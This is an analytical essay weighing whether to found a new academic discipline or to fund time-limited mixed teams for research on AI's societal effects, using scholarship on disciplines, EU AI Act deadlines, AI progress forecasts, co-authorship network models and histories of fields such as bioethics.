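# New disciplines or time-limited mixed teams for urgent research on the effects of AI

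## The choice between a new discipline and a time-limited mixed team

AI-impact research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems affect people, institutions and the economy, rather than how to build them. Its subjects range from employment and schooling to elections and war, and universities have no single place for it. A university could create one by founding a new discipline, with its own departments, journals and doctorates. A funder could instead bring together researchers from existing departments to work on one problem for a fixed term before they return to their earlier work. The choice is most pressing when governments, employers or schools want an answer within months or a few years.

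How AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) affect entry-level jobs is a question of this kind. Labour economists can compare the hiring of young workers in occupations that use agents heavily with hiring elsewhere, and try to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates or a slump in one industry. They need computer scientists to test which tasks the agents do reliably, because payroll records don't contain that information. Sociologists and management researchers can interview and observe people inside firms to find out whether employers drop their trainees or give them different work. Education researchers study how beginners become experts, and so what a profession could lose if nobody does beginners' work any more. Each of these groups can address part of the question, but none trains its students to answer all of it. Research on AI's other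 effects also spans many disciplines. Hacker (2025), in *Approaching AI research and its impact from all angles*, describes an Oxford University Press collection on AI in society that has eleven sections, including one on labour, and contributors from various disciplines.

### Disciplines, fields and teams

A discipline is a body of knowledge with its own departments, doctorates, journals, funding panels and job market. In *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*, part of his book *In Defense of Disciplines*, the sociologist Jerry Jacobs (2013) emphasizes the departments, arguing that a subject becomes a discipline when many colleges grant degrees in it. By that test, which doesn't measure intellectual standing, physics was well established in the United States in 2009 and astronomy much less so, since 812 institutions offered a bachelor's degree in physics and 119 offered one in astronomy.

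A field is a community of researchers with shared questions and methods, whether or not it has the institutions of a discipline. Demography has a scholarly association, journals and regular conferences, but almost no stand-alone departments, so its new PhDs look for posts in sociology, economics or public health. Translational science, which turns laboratory findings into treatments, had journals and societies when Jacobs wrote, and the University of Pennsylvania was opening an institute for it with more than 800 investigators in a $370 million complex. By his account it still had no departments or doctoral programmes, so it was not a discipline.

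In *Typologies of Interdisciplinarity*, Klein (2017) treats multidisciplinary work as juxtaposition, in which several disciplines address one problem and each keeps its own methods. She treats interdisciplinary work as integration, in which researchers combine methods or ideas from several disciplines in one piece of work. A report on entry-level jobs with one chapter by an economist and another by a computer scientist is multidisciplinary. It becomes interdisciplinary if the economist's estimate depends on the computer scientist's tests, for instance because the two have sorted occupations by the share of tasks that AI agents can complete.

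A mixed team is a group of researchers from several disciplines who work together on one problem but stay in their home disciplines. Its work may be multidisciplinary or interdisciplinary. A time-limited programme funds and organises one or more mixed teams until an end date that the funder sets at the start.

### What each arrangement supplies

A discipline gets much of its strength from a loop that Jacobs described to the US National Research Council in *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities* (2013). Departments teach undergraduates, student numbers justify teaching posts, the posts go to people with doctorates in the subject, and those people train the next doctoral students. The loop produces a steady supply of trained researchers and gives them a career to aim at. Jacobs also draws on the social theorist Stephen Turner's point that people with the same training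 can judge one another's work. A discipline therefore has standards of evidence, and reviewers who know them. Turner also likens disciplines to cartels, because they keep jobs for holders of their own degrees. Jacobs accepts part of the comparison but sees a benefit, because a partly sheltered job market lets people spend years on a difficult technique or a speculative line of research. Over decades, their work forms a literature in which later authors build on earlier ones and correct them.

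A time-limited programme has to borrow all of this from its members' disciplines, but it offers speed, a defined problem and the freedom to stop. It can start work without founding a department or waiting for a first class of doctoral students to graduate. The funder can choose members for the problem, whereas a department, as Jacobs points out, must hire partly for breadth of teaching and so cannot aim only at research output. A programme is also easier to stop, because a team with an end date needs a fresh decision to carry on. A department with permanent staff and enrolled students has good reason to look for new questions once the old one has lost its importance.

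### The argument for disciplines

The sociologist Andrew Abbott gives a historical reason to expect disciplines to outlast attempts to replace them, summarised in *Andrew Abbott, "The Context of Disciplines"* (2014), seminar notes on a chapter of his book *Chaos of Disciplines*. The American system of disciplines took shape when universities were numerous and decentralised, academic employment was growing faster than it has since, and professions were starting to require degrees. Disciplines came to organise the national labour market for academics as well as the internal divisions of each university. If one university abolished its departments, its staff and students would therefore hold credentials that other universities might not recognise. In Abbott's account, interdisciplinary work follows problems, which "have their own life cycle", whereas a discipline operates on a larger scale than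 any one problem. He expects both disciplines and interdisciplinary work to persist.

This is an argument against a department of AI and employment. It is a weaker argument against a discipline for AI-impact research as a whole, which would still have enough problems to study if any one of them passed. Abbott's history is also about American disciplines, and it explains why disciplines are hard to displace but doesn't show whether they answer urgent questions well.

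Jacobs argues more directly against organising universities around problems, using AIDS as his example. Medical researchers developed the drug combinations that suppress the virus, and epidemiologists mapped the likely course of the epidemic. They needed to know of each other's work, but Jacobs doubts that either group needed long training in the other's subject. He thinks conferences, review articles and research centres could have kept them in touch without a department of AIDS studies. He also cites schools of education, which have brought the relevant disciplines together for a century, yet educational shortfalls and disparities persist. This example is weaker, since nobody knows how education would have fared without these schools.

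Jacobs also disputes the diagnosis behind many calls for reform. In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell described disciplines as tight clusters, with important topics neglected in the gaps between them. Stanley Milgram, writing in the same volume, thought that several disciplines converged on every interesting problem. Jacobs sides with Milgram, because psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists and economists have all worked on education. *Re-appraising disciplines* (Albert, Vuolanto and Laberge, 2022) also challenges the picture of disciplines as silos. Entry-level employment seems to be another topic that several disciplines study. If so, there are too few people combining their findings, and a new discipline would mostly add one more group studying the same topic.

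Jacobs calculates that if 20 disciplines have 20 specialties each, the 400 specialties can form 79,800 pairs. A university could build units for only a small fraction of these pairs, and each unit would be narrow. Pennsylvania State University had 21 research centres for homeland security alone. Most described themselves as interdisciplinary, and their subjects ranged from information security to the air inside buildings.

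Abbott and Jacobs are defending disciplines that already exist. Their arguments give little reason to found a new one for AI, and most are compatible with mixed teams whose members keep their posts in economics or computer science. A new discipline may still form without anyone planning it. Jacobs (2017) observes in *The Role of Disciplines in Interdisciplinary Exchange* that successful interdisciplinary breakthroughs typically lead to new fields organised much like the old ones. In his 2013 talk, his example was nanotechnology, which by then had more than 75 journals and, according to some analysts of its publications, was already dividing into at least four fields.

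### The argument for temporary teams

Gibbons, Limoges and colleagues (1994), in *The New Production of Knowledge*, distinguish two ways of doing research. In "Mode 1", academics set the problems, work within a discipline and answer to their peers in it. In "Mode 2", the problem arises in what they call a context of application, where the interests of the people who will use the result shape the work from the beginning. They call this research transdisciplinary, meaning that the solution lies beyond any single contributing discipline and may not fit back into those disciplines afterwards. Teams draw on government agencies, companies and consultancies as well as universities. Their membership changes as the needs of the problem change, and they dissolve once they have solved or redefined the problem. Gibbons and colleagues name flexibility and response time as the crucial factors, which makes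 such teams attractive for a question with a deadline.

Gibbons and colleagues argue that a team's knowledge survives after it dissolves, because members carry their experience to the next problem and their network of contacts persists. This is plausible for know-how. It helps less if a labour ministry wants to check, five years later, how a team estimated the number of lost trainee posts, because Gibbons and colleagues expect results to spread mainly as people move between problems, and only secondarily through journals and conferences.

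A harder problem is how to judge quality. In *'Mode 2' Revisited* (2003), Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons, who co-wrote the 1994 book with three others, concede that in Mode 2 nobody can reliably say who counts as a peer, and that clear criteria of quality may no longer exist. They propose accepting several definitions of quality. Jacobs says that research communities need disciplines to evaluate and certify scholarship, and that interdisciplinary settings have trouble reproducing this. In research on entry-level jobs, an economist might reject a causal claim that rests on interviews in six firms, and an ethnographer might reject a conclusion about those firms from someone who had never visited one. A mixed team has to settle such disputes itself or find reviewers from each discipline who will.

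This literature also offers little proof that temporary teams are faster. Nowotny and colleagues describe the 1994 book as a reflective essay, not an empirical study. In *Re-thinking new knowledge production*, Hessels and van Lente (2008) reviewed its reception among scholars and concluded that it identifies important trends but has "severe conceptual problems"; they recommended investigating its five main claims separately. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), the gains from large multidisciplinary "wars" on poverty, cancer and drugs were sometimes invaluable but fell short of what their backers had promised. Its author still expects more from carefully coordinated work on specific questions.

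*Interdisciplinary Approaches to Understanding Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) was written for the Computing Community Consortium, which advises US policymakers on computing research. It traces problems such as biased algorithms and pervasive surveillance partly to the training of computer scientists, which concentrates on building tools and neglects the values and institutions around them. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues recommend that computing researchers, humanists and social scientists share both the leadership and the daily work of projects. Their argument supports mixed teams but gives little support to short ones, since they ask for large research centres and for awards that run beyond the usual two or three years, because they think changing a culture takes time. A funder who wants one estimate by next year has a narrower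 aim, and could accept their reasons for mixing disciplines without accepting their timetable.

In *On the Importance of AI Research Beyond Disciplines*, Dignum, Casey and colleagues (2024) give reasons for caution about both arrangements. They warn against "exclusionary silos" around the study of AI and society, which would repeat the disciplinary model. They also hold that each project beyond the disciplines must create its own methodology, slowly and with care for the traditions it draws on. A two-year programme has little time for this. They note, too, that academic promotion still depends on contributions to existing disciplines. Some of the programme's members will be applying for jobs in their old disciplines before it ends.

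### Arrangements in between

Large American universities already run permanent departments alongside more flexible units. The most common flexible unit is the research centre, which brings together staff from several departments around a topic and usually depends on outside grants. Jacobs counted 140 at Northwestern University and 77 at Princeton, and found an average of more than 100 at the 25 leading research universities. A centre can respond to a practical concern or a funding opportunity without the long commitment of a department. But it is also insecure, because in Jacobs's view hiring and stable employment depend on departments. He cites Roger Geiger and Creso Sá's finding that Duke University did not renew most of its interdisciplinary initiatives after five years. He thinks five years is too short, since hardly any doctoral students could be recruited and graduate in that time.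 But a centre set up to answer one question by a set date might close after five years simply because it had finished its work.

An institute is usually a larger and longer-lived centre, sometimes with its own building and staff. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues ask for centres on this scale, led by people from computing, the humanities and the social sciences. An institute gives a mixed team time to develop common methods, but it also creates an organisation with an interest in its own survival.

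A joint appointment splits one person's post between two departments, or between a department and a centre. Jacobs doubts that such posts unite disciplines. He expects a philosopher hired jointly into philosophy and education to have most effect on the philosophy of education, which is already an established specialty. Such a limited effect may be enough for AI-impact research. An economist with half a post in computer science can learn to read a test of an AI agent, and teach colleagues to read it, without merging the two subjects.

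Universities can also train people without founding a discipline, through a doctoral programme in an existing department. A student in economics or sociology would write a thesis on AI and employment, take some computer science courses, and leave with a degree that employers recognise. Demography has lasted for decades largely as such a specialty. But the host department still controls appointments and may lose interest in the specialty. Lighter options include the summer schools for doctoral students and cross-training fellowships for postdoctoral researchers that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues recommend.

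One question may call for more than one of these approaches. A centre could host a two-year team to measure how AI agents have affected junior hiring so far. Meanwhile, an economics department could train a few doctoral students to study how people acquire expertise when machines do the beginner's work, since that question will still need an answer in twenty years.

### The decisions in order

Someone who has to choose an arrangement for a particular question can take the decisions in this order, since each narrows the ones after it:

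1. Set the date after which an answer would come too late to be useful. Compare it with the field-formation lag, the time from the first call for a new field until its members train, hire and review their own people, and with the start-up lag, the time a new team needs before it produces results.
2. Examine what became of comparable attempts, both new fields (machine behaviour, a proposal to study AI systems with the methods of behavioural science, is one) and programmes that addressed a single problem.
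3. Choose how to pay. Proposals that span distant disciplines have tended to do worse in open grant competitions, so the work may need a dedicated call, a competition that admits only proposals on one problem or only interdisciplinary ones and has its own reviewers.
4. Decide whether to recruit specialists who will move into the subject from elsewhere or researchers who already span several disciplines, and settle what posts they will hold when the money ends.
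5. Agree how the team will divide the work and resolve disputes over evidence, who can close it, and who will look after its data afterwards.
6. Decide before the work begins where the results will appear and who will review them. A report that reaches a ministry in time may do little for an economist's next job application, and a journal article that would help may appear after the ministry has made its decision.

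## Comparing the time available with the time a discipline takes to form

To set a deadline for a research question, a funder has to know who will use the answer and what they will decide with it. A ministry that decides its training budget in October cannot base that budget on a study of trainee posts that arrives in November. In research on the effects of AI, the deadline can come from a law, the replacement of the AI systems under study, or a forecast that conditions are about to change.

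### Legal deadlines

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for credit among the high-risk uses. The rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. The rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate apply from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, these dates are about twelve and twenty months away.

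Researchers have less time than that. Suppose an employer wants to know, before the duties begin, whether its CV-sorting software disadvantages older applicants. If changing supplier takes six months, the employer needs the answer by June 2027. A legislator who asks whether the rules have made hiring fairer has a much later deadline, because nobody can observe the rules' effects until the rules apply.

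Legal dates also move. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extension to August 2025, and the EU gave the delay as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A team working towards December 2027 might therefore gain time, but it would be rash to count on that. The people writing the standards could also use evidence about hiring or exam software before then, while they are still drafting.

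### The replacement of AI systems

The results of testing an AI system apply to that system, and developers replace their systems quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* in April 2026. The update took account of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December, all three companies had newer flagship models. A team that started testing the older models in April and reported in December would have described systems that were no longer the best available.

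Results from tests of AI models may be going out of date faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026, cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's current progress is about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If test results go out of date in proportion, a result that once stayed current for a year would now last about six months, or between four and nine months across METR's range.

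Some kinds of evidence age faster than others. Payroll records for 2026 will still show who firms hired in 2026, whatever developers release next, but a list of the tasks an AI agent completes reliably needs revising with each generation of models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, plan to repeat their own evaluations regularly as models improve. A team studying entry-level jobs could do the same, keeping its tasks and scoring fixed so that its economists can compare one year's agents with the next year's. Each round of tests would then have to meet the technical deadline, but the project as a whole could run longer.

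### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November, mainly because of METR's estimate. Every forecaster in the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without it. The forecasters also give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

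A funder should treat these dates as less firm than a legal deadline. In the group's simpler extrapolations, the superhuman AI researcher arrives between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, while one version of its full model has a median of February 2027. Some of the evidence comes from AI companies' staff reporting on their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

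The forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In April Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, brought forward his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later they inferred that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of this by November had been less than 4 per cent. A funder who set a programme's end date by one of these forecasts might have to change it within a quarter. It would be safer to ask for a first result early and decide then whether the question still matters.

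Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published their essay on the same day as the November forecast. They too expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They are also less convinced that AI is close to automating research. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

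These two forecasts conflict over research automation, but on the wider effects they are partly about different things. An AI system that can do a junior lawyer's work could exist in 2027, before many law firms have reorganised their training, supervision and billing around it. The AI Act is an example of slow institutional change, since the Commission proposed it in 2021 and it will take full effect only in 2028. But a firm can stop hiring trainees within a few months. Both forecasts therefore give a reason to measure junior hiring soon. They differ much more on how useful a new discipline would be if it were ready in the mid-2030s.

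### How many authors a field needs

One way to estimate the field-formation lag is to look at how researchers in new fields come to work together. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied nine fields, ranging from cosmic strings in theoretical physics to nanotechnology. They represented each field as a network in which every author is a point and a link joins two authors who have written a paper together. The number of links, E, grew with the number of authors, N, according to a simple rule:

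E = E_i N^α

Here E_i and α are constants that differ from field to field. If α were 1, doubling the number of authors would double the number of links, and the average author would have no more co-authors than before. In all nine fields α was greater than 1. In sustainability science it was 1.27, so doubling the number of authors multiplied the number of links by about 2.4. Because each link belongs to two authors, the mean number of links per author is 2E/N, which equals

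2E_i N^(α−1)

and rises as the field grows.

A new field starts as scattered groups whose members write only with one another. As the average number of co-authors per person rises, a few people publish with members of other groups, and the groups begin to connect. At a critical point, a single cluster, the "giant connected component", starts to take in most of the authors, and a chain of co-authorships then links nearly any two people in the field. Bettencourt and Kaiser regard this as a sign that a topic has become a field, since people can collaborate so widely only if they share questions, concepts and methods.

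The number of authors at the critical point ranged from 18 in research on H5N1 influenza to 6,285 in sustainability science. It was 171 in quantum computing, 915 in string theory and 1,460 in nanotechnology. For sustainability science E_i is 0.15, so the rule gives 0.15 × 6,285^1.27, or about 10,000 links. Doubling that and dividing by 6,285 authors gives a mean of 3.18 links per author, close to the 3.05 that Bettencourt and Kaiser measured directly. The fit is much worse for nanotechnology, where the rule gives 1.93 and the direct measurement was 3.72. Bettencourt and Kaiser explain that the rule tends to underestimate the number of links while a network is small.

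Research on the effects of AI draws on many specialties, so sustainability science and nanotechnology are closer comparisons than influenza research. But two fields are a small sample, and their critical numbers differ by a factor of more than four.

Bettencourt and Kaiser measure a field's development by its number of authors instead of by years, because fields that grow at very different speeds then follow similar patterns. Converting their results into years requires assuming a growth rate. Suppose that AI-impact research begins with 200 authors and that the number doubles every two years. Reaching N authors then takes 2 × log₂(N/200) years, which is about 5.7 years for nanotechnology's 1,460 authors and about ten years for sustainability science's 6,285.

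The starting figure of 200 is only an illustration, but data on past fields allow a rough check of the growth rate. Sustainability science accumulated 36,984 authors between 1974 and 2009. Even if it began with a single author, that is about 15 doublings in 35 years, so its average doubling time was at least 2.3 years. Nanotechnology accumulated 333,990 authors between 1990 and 2010, which implies an average doubling time of at least 1.1 years. The two-year doubling time lies between these lower limits. Money can speed up growth only to a limited extent, because newcomers need training before they publish. Bettencourt, Kaiser and their collaborators had earlier modelled the spread of a field as an epidemic with an incubation period.

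Growth doesn't guarantee that a field will cohere. In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) used software to sort 189,000 papers in condensed matter physics into 50 topics, and followed each topic's co-authorship network from 1992 to 2015. In 22 topics, the scattered groups joined into a loose, branching network, which then became dense. Some of the others stopped at the loose stage, and some never formed one large connected group.

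All 50 topics also lay within one established branch of physics. A topic can evidently pass the critical point without its own department or doctorate, so the estimate of 5.7 to ten years applies to a field and is probably too short for a discipline. Judging by the network model, mixed teams could also help a field to form. Near the critical point, Bettencourt and Kaiser's networks resembled dense groups joined by a few links. An economist and a computer scientist who publish together during a two-year project could supply one of those links.

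### How long the training takes

A new discipline has to train its own researchers, which takes longer than bringing existing ones together. Suppose a university decided in December 2026 to create a doctoral programme in AI-impact research. If approval took one to two years, an American doctorate five to six, and a first appointment one more, the first graduates to find academic posts would start seven to nine years after the decision, between late 2033 and late 2035.

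These durations are assumptions, and the length of the doctorate affects the total most. Jacobs commented that hardly any doctoral students could be recruited and graduate within a new centre's first five years, which is consistent with the American figure. If a university in a country with three-year doctorates approved the programme within a year, the total could fall to five years, and the first graduates would take up posts in late 2031.

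Even then the field would depend on other disciplines, because the first students' supervisors would hold doctorates in economics, computer science or sociology. If a field counts as training its own people only once its graduates have supervised doctoral students to completion, we must add another five or six years to the American calculation. The field would then take between 12 and 15 years to form.

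An existing department could move sooner. An economics department with a doctoral programme could admit a student in autumn 2027 to work on AI and employment, without needing approval for a new degree. The student would probably finish in 2032 or 2033, in time to help answer questions about the long-term effects of AI on careers but far too late for the EU's dates.

### How long earlier fields took

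The histories of real fields are a useful check on these calculations. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at how young fields grew and how philanthropists helped. He was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to apply the lessons to research on risks from advanced AI.

Muehlhauser's most detailed case is bioethics in the United States. Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center, the field's first major institute, in 1969. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics followed in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972 a survey of American medical schools found that none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of medical schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics. The field therefore took about 15 years to go from its first major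 institute to a regular place in the training of doctors. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

Bioethicists had some influence well before 1984. Tom Beauchamp, who joined the Kennedy Institute in 1973 or 1974, was the main author of the Belmont Report of 1978, one of the field's most influential documents. Theologians and philosophers did much of the early work, so the field drew on people from established disciplines while it built its own institutions. A research institute can therefore be useful years before a discipline exists, although the report came seven years after the Kennedy Institute was founded.

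Bioethics also had unusually little competition. Muehlhauser draws on the historian Robert Baker, who argues that the American Medical Association had left ethical questions to each doctor's judgement, so courts and government commissions looked elsewhere for experts. In Europe, medical associations kept their authority over the subject, and bioethicists had less influence. AI-impact research faces more competition, at least on employment, because economists and sociologists already study it and governments already consult them.

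American geriatrics grew more slowly, although it started with more. By the early 1980s it had its own journals, textbooks and professional societies, but it was still small for a country with a large generation approaching old age. The John A. Hartford Foundation then decided to focus almost entirely on geriatrics. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million, for purposes including research centres, doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and new teaching materials. It also worked with its grantees to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without this money. But the case shows that a specialty can have journals and societies and still need decades to train enough people.

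Muehlhauser wrote these histories from a limited reading of the sources, and he calls all but the account of bioethics especially tentative. Well-known successes also don't show how long a typical attempt takes. He also describes molecular nanotechnology, a proposal from the mid-1980s to build things atom by atom with tiny machines, which had still not attracted much funding or scientific attention when he wrote. Its advocates sought publicity before doing much technical work and were dismissive of chemists. He is unsure how much this held them back, since the idea may not be feasible. Still, founders of an AI-impact discipline would have reason to stay on good terms with economists and computer scientists, who would have to review their papers and train their first students.

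### Two foundations of 2026

Two American universities created new units for computing and its effects in 2026. One of them, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), opened a department of digital humanities, which uses digital tools to study culture and the methods of the humanities to study digital technology, including AI. UCLA faculty had researched the subject for more than 20 years, according to the University of California's *UCLA launches nation’s first digital humanities department* (2026). UCLA set up a teaching programme in 2010 for about 25 students a year, and by 2025–26 more than 200 undergraduates were taking the subject as a minor. The university made the programme a department after 16 years, largely because of student demand.

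The new department has about 18 affiliated faculty members and will award the first bachelor's degree in digital humanities in the United States. Digital humanities still fails Jacobs's test for a discipline because only one university is about to grant the degree.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison moved faster. Its College of Computing & Artificial Intelligence opened on 1 July 2026, seven years after the university had grouped the college's three units into a school. According to UW–Madison's *The future is now* (2026), the college inherited long-established departments of computer sciences and statistics and an information school, with more than 100 faculty and roughly 5,000 students in total. Its founding dean, Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau, said that creating it was almost the opposite of starting from scratch.

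In *The UW's AI Moment*, Schmitt reports that Arpaci-Dusseau remembers the release of ChatGPT as a shock. The college opened less than four years later, but the school it grew out of dated from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Wisconsin is therefore evidence of how quickly a university can reorganise existing disciplines, but it offers little guidance on how long it would take to recruit and train people for a subject that has no departments yet.

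### The dates side by side

The table compares these lags with the deadlines. The dates in its last column assume a start in December 2026. For each historical case, the date shows when a new field would reach the same stage if it took as long.

| Deadline or lag | Time from December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of a newly tested AI model, at the pace of 2026 | about 8 months | August 2027 |
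| EU rules for AI in hiring, exams and credit | 12 months | 2 December 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, in the AI Futures Project's forecast | up to 13 months | during 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 20 months | 2 August 2028 |
| Growth from 200 to 1,460 authors, doubling every two years | 5.7 years | 2032 |
| Wisconsin, from school to college | 7 years | 2033 |
| First graduates of a new American doctoral programme in academic posts | 7–9 years | 2033–2035 |
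| Growth from 200 to 6,285 authors, doubling every two years | about 10 years | 2036 |
| Bioethics, from first major institute to required teaching in most medical schools | 15 years | 2041 |
| UCLA, from programme to department | 16 years | 2042 |

All the deadlines fall before September 2028, and the shortest lag in the table ends about four years after that. Errors of a year or two in the assumptions would not close that gap. A new discipline would form too late for its researchers to tell employers whether their CV-sorting software is fair before the EU's rules apply, or to tell a labour ministry in 2027 whether AI agents have reduced junior hiring. A time-limited programme could at least attempt both, although its team would also need time to assemble and learn to work together.

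A new discipline could form in time to study questions about changes that take a decade or more. One is how people become experts when AI does beginners' work. Someone who joins a law firm or an engineering company in 2027 may not be a senior professional until the 2040s, and researchers cannot study the outcome before then. Another is whether children who use AI tutors throughout their schooling learn as well as earlier generations did. A child who started school in 2026 will be in school until about 2039.

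But some of the evidence for these slow questions exists only now. A researcher in 2040 who wants to know what trainees used to learn from routine work will need observations made while firms still gave trainees such work. A mixed team could collect those observations in 2027 and store them in a form later researchers can use. The final answer may then come from a new discipline, or from economists and sociologists who have taken up the subject.

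### Whether fields now form faster

The growth figures come mostly from the decades before 2010, and fields may now form more quickly. AI attracts a great deal of money and attention, and researchers can use AI tools to write code, search the literature and clean data. If the number of authors doubled every year, AI-impact research would grow from 200 authors to nanotechnology's critical number of 1,460 in 2.9 years and to sustainability science's 6,285 in five. If 1,000 authors already worked on it and their number doubled every two years, it would reach those thresholds in about 13 months and 5.3 years.

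So a connected research community could form before 2030 on favourable assumptions, but it would still have trouble meeting the EU's dates. To grow from 200 to 1,460 authors by December 2027, the field would have to double about every four months. To reach 6,285, it would have to double about every ten weeks. Even nanotechnology doubled no faster than about once every 13 months on average over 20 years.

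AI tools are also less help with the slower stages of forming a discipline. They may shorten the work on a thesis chapter, but universities still have to approve degrees, and departments can appoint graduates only when they have posts to fill. Disciplines also have to revisit their practices, teaching and standards with each new wave of AI tools, as Zheng (2026) points out in *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI*. A curriculum on the effects of AI agents designed in 2027 could need substantial revision before its first doctoral students graduated.

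Zheng also describes a much quicker way to bring disciplines together. Between January and early May 2026, 20 faculty fellows and 15 student interns from 14 schools and departments worked on 17 projects in a programme at Columbia University. Thirteen teams presented their work at the end of the semester. The pilot suggests that a university can assemble people from many departments in less time than it would take to approve a degree. It doesn't show whether such a group could produce reliable research on employment, because the projects concerned teaching with AI and the evidence consists mainly of volunteers' own reports.

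Institutions can also adopt a new practice quickly once somebody has developed it. A 1983 survey found ethics committees in only 4.3 per cent of the American hospitals it covered. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up, and by 1985 about 60 per cent of hospitals had one. But the commission could draw on more than a decade of work in bioethics. A new discipline of AI-impact research would have to do comparable work before anyone could adopt its methods as quickly.

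### Growth outside universities

A field might avoid the slow academic pipeline by growing in charities, companies and independent institutes. Much of the growth of AI safety, the study of how to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, has happened in such places. In mid-2016 the Open Philanthropy Project still regarded research on the risks of advanced AI as a nascent field. Ten years later METR, an independent research group, produced an estimate of AI progress that led the AI Futures Project, another independent group, to revise its forecasts. Kapoor and colleagues have also chosen to found a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, for their work on AI's effects.

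Such organisations can start work without waiting for a new degree, but they hire people trained in existing disciplines. They can publish quickly because they don't have to wait for a journal, which leaves readers to judge how far to trust the result. The November forecast appeared with a request for corrections. Publishing this way may be acceptable for a forecast that its authors revise every few months, but it would be harder to accept for a finding on hiring software that a regulator might have to defend in court.

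AI safety also developed slowly, taking roughly a decade to go from its nascent state in 2016 to its position in 2026, which is close to the network model's upper estimate. Advocacy outside universities can grow much faster. The American environmental movement had two full-time lobbyists in 1969, and by 1975 its twelve leading organisations employed 40. But a campaign can recruit people who already know how to lobby, whereas a new research field has to work out which methods its recruits should learn.

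An independent institute could host a mixed team working on a question that needs an answer in 2027. It could hire an economist, a computer scientist and a sociologist on fixed-term contracts, perhaps sooner than a university could. If the institute became permanent, it would be as insecure as a university research centre.

### Questions that outlast the deadlines

The best argument for founding a discipline anyway is that people will still be asking about the effects of AI long after 2028. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that in safety-critical uses the spread of AI lags decades behind its invention. If that is right, hospitals and courts will still be changing how they work in the 2040s. A discipline that took 15 years to form would then have trained researchers and a literature to build on midway through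 those changes.

This is a good reason to invest in long-term research on the effects of AI, but it doesn't make a new discipline any more useful for a decision in 2027. The long-term research may not need its own discipline either, since it could last as a specialty within existing departments, as demography has.

The argument also depends on which forecast is more accurate. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI could be doing much of the work of human researchers before a doctoral programme approved in 2027 had admitted its first class. Its students would then be preparing for an academic profession that might look very different when they graduated. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the same programme would have decades of useful work ahead of it. A university that cannot tell which to expect could begin with doctoral places in its existing departments, since changing a thesis topic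 is much easier than closing a department.

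## What became of two new fields and two problem-focused programmes

Estimates of how long a discipline takes to form don't show whether it will turn out as its founders hoped. Cognitive science and machine behaviour began as calls for a new field. Operational research grew out of teams of scientists who worked on problems for the British armed forces, and the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University ran on fixed-term grants. The four differ in how soon they produced useful results, how long they took to get their own posts and doctorates, and what is left of them now.

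### How cognitive science began

Cognitive science is the study of the mind by researchers from psychology, artificial intelligence, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. Useful work of this kind began long before the field had institutions. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were using computer models to simulate human problem solving in the mid-1950s (Gentner, 2019, *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*).

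In another early example, a mixed team of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the psychologist Merrill Garrett and the linguist Thomas Bever published experiments in 1968, nine years before cognitive science had a journal, on what makes a sentence hard to understand. They took their theory of sentence structure from linguistics and tested it with psychological methods, such as asking people to rebuild scrambled sentences. Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, calls this classic early cognitive science, although none of the three had notable expertise outside his own discipline.

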